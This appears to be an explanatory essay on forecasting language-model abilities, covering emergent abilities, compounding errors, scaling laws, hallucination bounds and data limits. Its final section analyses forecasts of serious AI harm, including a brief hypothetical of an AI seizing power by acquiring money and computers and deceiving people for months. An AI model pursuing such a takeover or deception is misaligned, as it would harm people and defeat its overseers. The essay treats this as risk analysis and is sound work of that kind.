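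Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 fits both accounts. ARC Prize found that it wrote itself notes in a compact, algebra-like code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus had argued in 2022 that language models would stay weak at understanding the world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, and Astra succeeded with the help of symbols. But nobody had built this notation into the harness, and in the standard set-up Astra had no program that could run it. In a separate test where it could run code, it also wrote maze solvers and search programs. Whether that counts as the model reasoning or as a hybrid system depends on where one draws the line between a model and its tools.

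## Can a capability be forecast before it appears?

Predicting which failures newer models will get rid of is much harder than identifying them afterwards. Developers can estimate a large model's loss from cheap training runs, but the scaling formula contains no term for any particular skill. To forecast a test score, they have to relate scale or loss to that score, and most forecasts go wrong at this step.

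### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical task that requires such an ability, models up to a certain size score no better than chance, and larger ones score well above it. Their examples included judging logical arguments and understanding figures of speech.

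If smaller models all score at chance on a task, extrapolating from their scores predicts that larger models will too. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a larger model could acquire a useful or dangerous ability that its predecessors showed no sign of.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, the GPT models seem to gain arithmetic suddenly if only a completely correct answer counts. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would need to change to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

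Suppose, for example, that a model is solving a sum with a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 40 to 60, 80 and 95 per cent, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 3 to 2, 1 and 0.25. The share of completely correct answers rises from 1 to 8, 33 and 77 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores of 1 and 8 per cent might well conclude that the model couldn't add.

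One reply is that partial credit often rewards answers that are of no use. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure and improves smoothly under another. Forecasting depends less on the answer than on whether some finer measure improves early enough to give a warning.

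Some jumps in ability may reflect a real threshold. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Scoring therefore doesn't have to explain every jump. But the tasks in the 2022 paper were far less controlled, so this result doesn't show that the jumps there had such a cause.

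### Success over many steps

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has n steps and one wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p³, and the whole task with

P(success) = p^n

The argument janus made about GPT-3 uses this calculation. If the chance of success on each token rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of success on all of 100 tokens rises from about 0.003 to 90 per cent.

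The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 90 per cent accuracy per step, the model can manage about 7 steps, at 99 per cent 69, and at 99.9 per cent 693. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, even when the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, a change that would barely show in a test of single steps.

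In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate per step.

| Computation | Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 10 | 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 100 | 97.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1,000 | 98.75% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 10,000 | 99.375% | 53% | 111 steps |

The score on the 100-step task stays close to zero at first and then climbs above 50%, even though the underlying improvement is regular. A researcher who tested only the two smallest models on 100 questions would see about 0 or 1 correct answers from each and have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

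The formula can also support pessimism. If the error rate per step stopped falling at 1 per cent, the model would never get past 69 steps, no matter how much more computation its developers used, unless it learned to find and correct its own mistakes.

### Measuring long tasks

Real models may not fit the formula, because their errors may depend on one another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

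Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. The larger models in each family stayed accurate for many more turns than the smaller ones, although their first-turn accuracy differed little. The researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

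A constant accuracy of about 95 per cent per turn would explain a 50 per cent success rate after 15 turns, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100 per cent, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. A model trained to continue text plausibly may follow a series of mistakes with another.

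Greater size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier totals in the record were correct, but they were still less accurate when those totals were wrong. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. A forecast based only on model size would therefore have missed the effect of this training.

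Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80 per cent success. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried managed more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these counts would correspond to success rates of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent per addition, so a test of single additions could hardly have told the three models apart.

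These results support the claim that small gains per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. They are weaker evidence about real work, where steps differ in difficulty, several plans may be acceptable and a worker can often undo a mistake. The researchers point out that doing well on a task like theirs is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real tasks.

### From computation to loss to score

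The most direct way to forecast a score has two stages. A scaling law first predicts the loss from the planned computation, and a second formula converts the loss into a test score. The usual choice for the second is an S-shaped curve:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the loss, and the other four letters are constants that researchers fit separately for each test. The curve is flat near chance, rises as the loss falls, and then levels off.

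Hu and colleagues tested the second stage by itself. They supplied the loss that each model actually reached, so every error came from the curve that converts loss to score. The curve was wrong by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks, but many of the scores hardly varied, so a small error is weak evidence that it predicts well. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions, it was wrong by 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score of the models used for the fit. The curve's errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new training runs of a familiar kind.

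Their own method replaces the curve with a small neural network that takes the probabilities of individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of a training run. The network predicted scores over the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points, which suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information.

Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they share pretraining data. If so, a developer who enlarges a model without changing the data can rely on the loss to predict abilities much more than an outsider who compares models from different companies.

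Other researchers leave out the loss and fit the success rate directly to computation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used

−ln(success rate) = E + A/C^α

where C is the computation and E, A and α are fitted constants. They tried to predict how well a model with 12 billion parameters would solve school mathematics problems, using only cheaper models from the same family. The forecasts became reliable once the largest of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. With one attempt per problem, the remaining error was about 10 per cent of the left-hand side. For a true success rate of 5 per cent, that would mean a forecast between about 3.7 and 6.7 per cent. If the cheaper models were much further from the target, the fitted constants changed with each model added.

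Replacing computation with the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution produced a more stable formula. Its constants hardly changed when it was fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the large model's computation. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those from computation, but it requires that probability for the large model too, so a forecast made before training would have to predict the probability separately.

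### From many existing models

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can collect the scores of models that others have released. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 7,000 model versions, most of them post-trained. For each of six tests, they drew a curve showing the score that 98 per cent of models should fall below at a given amount of pretraining computation. The curve estimates what good post-training can achieve from that much pretraining. At 10^24 operations, the estimate is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics.

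They tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and comparing them with models from the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. A curve drawn far too high would also pass this check, because 100 per cent of the new models would fall below it. A second measure, which penalises curves that are too high, was also stable on those four tests. In mathematics, the newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so a forecast from pretraining computation alone would have been too low.

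Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of computation both groups covered. Their results therefore show whether a curve stays valid for a few months, but not how well it predicts the performance of models larger than any in the data.

Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the curve on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. Models pretrained with more computation sometimes scored lower. So a low score from a pretrained model is a poor guide to what the model could do after post-training, especially in mathematics.

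### From small models with extra help

If small models score zero on a test, researchers can make the test easier until their scores show a trend. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on varying amounts of task data in 2024 and fitted a formula relating performance to the amount of data. The formula can estimate how a larger model would do without fine-tuning.

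Van Adrichem and colleagues give hints instead. They show the model part of a correct solution, hide some of the words in a complete one, or let a second model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token. In its simplest form, their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))

where C is the logarithm of the computation and H is the amount of help. More help raises the score in much the same way as more computation, so the results with hints reveal how one can be exchanged for the other. To forecast a large model's unaided score, they put in its computation and set H to zero.

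They applied this to a series of pretrained models and to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent without help, and so would have seemed to lack the ability completely. The largest model, trained with 10^23 operations, scored 25.9 per cent. The hinted formula, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of that computation, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

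Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary curves could be far too high or far too low. In one case, a curve based on two small models predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

This is the best evidence so far that a near-zero score can hide a predictable improvement, but the test favoured the method in some respects. The main figures leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. The forecast for GSM8K also relied on several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each of the original sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also requires correct worked solutions, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved.

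### From proxy measures

A proxy measure rises and falls with the score of interest but is easier to measure. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions by experts and recorded how well the models predicted each token, for example how often the expert's next token was among a model's top five predictions. A model that can't solve a problem by itself may still rate the crucial step as likely after reading the steps before it.

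They used combinations of these measures to rank 18 models on tests they hadn't used to choose the combination. These rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings based on loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. The best single measure varied from test to test, and even one chosen with knowledge of all the results reached only 0.62.

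A ranking doesn't show when a model will reach a given score. To forecast that, Patel and colleagues followed models during training and predicted their accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation. Their predictions had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or computation.

| Starting point | What researchers predicted | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (Hu and colleagues) | Scores on 66 tasks | Future loss already known | 3.56 points on average |
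| Computation (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues) | Success in school mathematics | About 100 times the computation | About 10% of the logarithm of the success rate |
| Existing models (Zhang and colleagues) | Upper range of scores | Three months, at similar computation | Within 2 points of the intended share on four of six tests |
| Small models with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | GSM8K score of the largest model | 1,000 times the computation | Less than 3 points |
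| Predictions on worked solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Accuracy later in training | 18 times the computation | About half that of other methods |

The errors in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

### Where forecasts fail

Successful forecasts on chosen tests don't mean that most abilities are predictable. In a 2025 survey by Lourie and colleagues, as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved reliably with scale. On the others, scores jumped, fell, or fell and then recovered. A finer measure makes the scores more regular on some of these tasks, but not all.

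Some of the irregularity comes from badly tuned small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as how far each update moves the parameters, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fit grow as the forecast extends to larger models.

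All the forecasts in the table are also retrospective. The researchers held back existing results and checked whether their method could reproduce them. That is a reasonable test, but it lets researchers try several methods and present the one that worked, which someone forecasting the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained yet can't do.

### Naming the ability in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that unpredicted abilities can't confirm the scaling hypothesis. They divide it into a weak version, on which loss falls with computation according to a power law, and a strong version, on which new abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls. The weak version is easy to test, because the loss might stop falling, but few people would care about it if lower loss had no connection with ability. The strong version connects the two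 but doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if an expected ability doesn't appear, a defender can always answer that the model is still too small.

The likelihood ratio from the earlier section on errors makes the objection more precise. The prediction "Some new ability will appear in the next model" is likely to come true if the strong version is true, but about as likely if developers merely add practice problems for popular tests, so its success is hardly evidence for either explanation. The prediction "A model trained in this way with ten times the computation will score between 20 and 30 per cent on this test" is much less likely to come true unless the forecaster has understood something about scaling.

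The objection applies to surprises that people describe only afterwards, and is weaker when someone fixed the test beforehand, as with the image bet and the ARC-AGI puzzles. The forecasting methods above go further by turning the strong version into numerical predictions that can turn out wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions, measures and planned analysis before running an experiment. This would also keep researchers from choosing a method in hindsight.

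Skeptics also worry that even a correct forecast of an exam score may be a poor guide to what a model can do outside the exam. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to think the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has shown that they do so in language models.

### What a low score says about a larger model

Two models can both score zero on a long, all-or-nothing task even if one is much closer to success. A model that gets 50 per cent of steps right and one that gets 90 per cent right would both almost certainly score zero on a hundred 100-step problems. At the rate of improvement in the invented example above, the weaker model would need about 200 times as much computation just to catch up with the stronger one.

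To tell such models apart, researchers need partial scores, success rates for single steps or results with hints, preferably from models of several sizes. If these improve steadily with size, a larger model will probably score above zero. If they don't improve at all, there is much less reason to expect that scaling will produce the ability. A low score with help does not rule out the ability in a larger model. In the GSM8K experiment, models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12 per cent even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution except the final answer, but the largest model scored more than twice that without help.

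## Are some errors beyond the reach of scale?

Forecasts based on smaller models assume that improvement will continue with scale. Some researchers expect certain errors to persist at any scale because of how language models generate text, what they learn from, or the fact that they stop learning after training.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that errors accumulate as a model generates text. In his argument, each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. His slides for a New York University seminar, described in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, give the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, which is the previous section's p^n formula with p = 1 − e. LeCun concluded that such models can't be made factual or controllable.

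Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The assumption about repair makes the largest difference. Miranda suggests a model in which an answer is either on track or off track and can return with some probability r at each step. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

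P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

If the chance of an error at each step (e) is 1 per cent and the chance of repairing one (r) is 10 per cent, the chance that the text is on a correct path falls to 91 per cent and stays there however long the text gets. Without repair, it would be 0.004 per cent after 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas on models paired with a checker such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results yet.

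Some of the evidence on the other two assumptions suggests that language models do worse than LeCun's formula predicts. *LongProc* (2025) extrapolated from accuracy on outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, assuming a constant error rate, and found that models generally did worse than this extrapolation on longer outputs. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than it would if errors were independent.

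Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models keeping a running total made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully fix this, but deleting earlier turns from the prompt helped. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and their written reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. They had stopped copying their mistakes but had not repaired them, and the researchers still counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total.

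A checker makes it possible to correct errors along the way. If the proof checker Lean rejects a line of a proof, the software running the model can discard the line and have the model try again. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of steps wrong, has three independent tries at each, and the checker catches every error. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then fail, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from about 0.003 per cent to about 90 per cent. The gain is much smaller without a reliable checker, or if the model makes the same mistake on every try.

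Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun in a different way. They argue that most tokens are easy, and that nearly all the risk comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections. If k of the n tokens are key, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9 per cent of tokens depend strongly on distant text. If the other tokens were always right and the key ones were wrong 1 per cent of the time, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 40 per cent of the time. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9 per cent, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid this, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, and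 acknowledge that they haven't fitted their formula to data.

LeCun also argues, without relying on the formula, that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80 per cent of the total, but that the rest are too varied to cover. He adds that a string of random characters in the prompt can be enough to produce nonsense. This argument is about how well models generalise, and the 15-puzzle and car wash results suggest that they do so well in some cases and badly in others.

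### Facts that appear only once

Some false statements don't depend on the length of an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The number of facts that appear only once in a text helps estimate how many are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a similar bound for models whose probabilities match how often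 things are true, but did not allow for the answer "I don't know".

The 2025 proof compares generating statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. It treats a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tests this on an equal mix of true and false statements. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures the overall mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies half of them. If δ is also small, as it usually is after pretraining, the bound on the error rate is close to 100 per cent.

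The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so correcting the text wouldn't remove the problem. Adding parameters wouldn't remove it either. More text would repeat some of the rare facts, but it would also bring in new ones that appear only once.

Abstaining does remove the false statements. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is useless as a predictor of text. Post-training can teach a model to abstain only where it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with one chance in 365 then has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

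p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses one point, as in the AA-Omniscience test, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should answer only above 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests, and doubt that a few extra tests for invented facts would have much effect. A model that abstains still lacks the birthday, and would need a search tool or another source to find it.

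### Proofs that cover every program

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that every model must make errors, whatever its size. One proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once.

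This proof is weak because its "right answers" are chosen only to contradict the models and need not concern anything people want to know. The proof also applies to every other kind of computer program. A second theorem states that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but its printed proof doesn't work. It assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model again gets only one question. Assigning the questions using a list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

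Another of their proofs concerns a real problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could add a table of corrections and obtain the program that Turing had ruled out. But a model that may abstain can avoid false answers by running a program, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise answering "I don't know". Like any computer, it will still leave some questions open forever.

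### One pass through a fixed network

In the 2024 interview, LeCun called the reasoning of language models primitive because they spend the same amount of computation on every token.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with ordinary numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits can't solve certain step-by-step problems at every length. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. If they're right, a network with more layers might handle longer lists, but for any fixed number of layers some list would be too long.

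Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each pass has to work out only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that, with enough written steps, transformers can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

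Measurements by Sinha and colleagues are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer immediately, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. A network could in theory do those additions in parallel, so the results don't directly test the theorem. The failure at four reflects what the model had learned more than what its depth allows.

LeCun expected systems that plan their answers within a few years, but he thought their design would be extremely different from that of language models. The reasoning models released since then still generate one token at a time. His remaining objection is that generating many candidate answers as text and choosing the best is very wasteful. He argues that a system should instead improve an abstract representation of its answer before putting it into words. This objection about efficiency is a reason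 to prefer another design, but it doesn't show that the present one must fail.

### Claimed ceilings on reliability and knowledge

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling that no model can exceed on a given task:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ceiling is 1 for formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, so the theory doesn't rule out perfect performance on them. It is lower for factual questions and unclear specifications, but more context can raise it. For creative writing, part of the gap below 1 is permanent because the right answer depends on taste.

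This ceiling limits how well a model can match one particular output, but other outputs may be just as good. Suppose an essay could have any of 16 equally likely titles, and the prompt narrows them to four equally good ones. The uncertainty falls from four bits to two, so R* is 0.5, but a model could still supply a good title every time. Majumdar allows for this in programming by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, and one could treat good titles the same way.

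Majumdar also calculates how reliability falls over long outputs, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. The same assumption weakens LeCun's argument. Majumdar's results show that reliability falls more slowly when a checker corrects errors along the way.

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, claims from experiments that some abilities hit a ceiling as models grow. In the OPT family, models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters all scored between 19 and 21 per cent on multiple-choice mathematics questions, while their loss fell by 31 per cent. Accuracy on arithmetic, however, rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent. A second family, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

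Marín ran these experiments in January 2024 on models that are small and old by current standards. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so a bias towards certain answers may have hidden whatever the models knew. Scores in the GSM8K series in the previous section also stayed near zero until the largest models. Newer systems have solved far harder mathematics, which rules out a general ceiling at this level. Marín doesn't claim one, and describes the results as limits of specific models rather than a failure of the whole approach.

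### The supply of text

Pretraining could also stop improving because developers run out of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters.

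The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much limited data adds to a model's loss. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term B/D^β is 0.04 under the 2022 constants and 0.01 under the 2024 ones, and adding parameters cannot reduce it. For the earlier hypothetical model with 14 trillion tokens, the values are 0.09 and 0.03. The term is small at 300 trillion tokens, but that is far more data than the original experiments covered. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text.

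Synthetic data, generated by models or other software, can add to the supply of training material. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that repeatedly training models on earlier models' output made them lose rare cases first. The result is different when something outside the model improves the data. The 15-puzzle model learned entirely from an algorithm's solutions. In mathematics and programming, a checker can discard wrong answers, so the remaining text is more accurate than the model's average output. Synthetic data is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check.

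*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many skills leave hardly any data. For example, there are few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations. The essay also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That would be a serious obstacle unless developers found a more efficient way to get the same improvement, but the calculation doesn't show that there is any particular skill reinforcement learning can't teach.

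### Learning after training

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. The same essay argues that a model with fixed parameters can't be generally intelligent, because general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Even on the essay's generous estimate that a human professional has practiced for 23 years, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Human opponents could also study AlphaStar's habits and adapt, while AlphaStar stayed the same.

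A language model with fixed parameters can still learn from its prompt, including its own notes. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent matches that of a hypothetical model completing every level with about 1.3 times as many actions as the human reference player. This comparison leaves out Astra's extensive training, whereas the AlphaStar comparison counts all of AlphaStar's practice. People also bring years of other experience to a new game, so neither comparison establishes how efficiently people and models learn.

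The essay also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, that claim is false.

Notes are a limited form of learning because they take up space in the prompt, and long prompts can make models less accurate. A surgeon's skill or a year's experience in a job may also be hard to write down. Researchers in continual learning are trying to let models keep updating their parameters after release. The main difficulty is that training on new material tends to erase what the model already knew. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reported that teaching a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning cut its score on an older set of questions by 89 per cent. When they updated only the memory parameters most relevant to the new facts, the model learned as much and its score fell by only 11 per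 cent. The experiment shows that a model can learn new facts with much less forgetting, but it didn't test whether a model can build up a skill over months of work.

### Some error or no ability

Even if a proof shows that a model will always make some errors, the model can still be very capable. Under LeCun's formula, a model with an error rate of 0.01 per cent per token would get a 1,000-token answer right about 90 per cent of the time. The formula rules out producing endless text without an error, but not succeeding at a task of any given length. The proofs about birthdays and invented "right answers" also don't rule out a system that reasons well, looks up what it doesn't know and abstains when it is unsure.

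An argument that an ability will never appear has to rule it out for every larger model. Turing's result rules out deciding whether every program stops, but that limit applies to all computers, not just text predictors. The results on network depth rule out some step-by-step problems, assuming the widely held belief about circuits is true, but only when the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. They are evidence against relying on a single pass through the network, which reasoning models don't do.

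Fixed parameters are the best candidate for a lasting limit on what scaling alone can achieve. A larger model still can't turn experience into lasting changes to its parameters, so any skill that requires such changes would stay out of reach. Nobody has shown which skills require them and which a model could acquire from notes. If developers solve continual learning, the limit would count against the narrow claim about pretraining but not the broad one. A shortage of text could also stop pretraining before some ability appears, but current formulas can't be used to identify any such ability.

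## How can systems that still make mistakes support a forecast of serious harm?

A system that will always make some errors may still be able to do serious harm. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said he was speaking for himself when he saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people, or that someone would overthrow the government, within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and adds that even most people who share his fears expect such dangers in a few years, not a few months. Current systems have done nothing close to this, so the forecast depends on a chain of inferences.

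| Step | Claim | How today's errors bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Systems can already do some dangerous tasks, at least sometimes | Directly, if the test brings out the system's best performance |
| Trend | The ability is growing at a known rate | Only through comparison with earlier models |
| Threshold | Beyond some level, the ability is enough for serious harm | Only if the harm requires the ability that failed |
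| Access | The system gets the tools, money or connections it needs to act | Errors make people slower to grant access |
| Insufficient safeguards | Nobody stops it in time | A system that misreads its instructions is harder to control |
| Harm | The system or its user makes the attempt, and damage follows | Errors can make the attempt fail, or cause damage themselves |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. If someone takes present ability as established and gives each of the other five steps a probability of 80 per cent, the whole chain has a probability of 33 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, that falls to 3 per cent, so moderate disagreements about each step become a tenfold disagreement about the outcome. But harm can happen in more than one way, and ten independent chains with a probability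 of 3 per cent each give a 26 per cent chance that at least one ends in harm.

### Strong and weak abilities

Suppose a job consists of ten kinds of task, and a system succeeds at nine of them 99 per cent of the time but at the tenth only 20 per cent. It completes all ten only about 18 per cent of the time, so an employer can't hand over the whole job, but an attacker can use the system for the tasks it does well and do the rest himself. A model may be good at finding flaws in software, for example, even if it mistakenly recommends walking to the car wash.

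Some harms require nearly everything to go right. A system that tried to seize power by itself would have to obtain money and computers, deceive people for months and cope with surprises. One clumsy message could expose it. The uneven abilities of current models are therefore much stronger evidence against an imminent takeover than against a criminal using a model to break into computers.

### Repeated attempts

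An unreliable system can still succeed if its user can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the pass@k formula from the experiments on reinforcement learning. When p is 30 per cent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 83 per cent.

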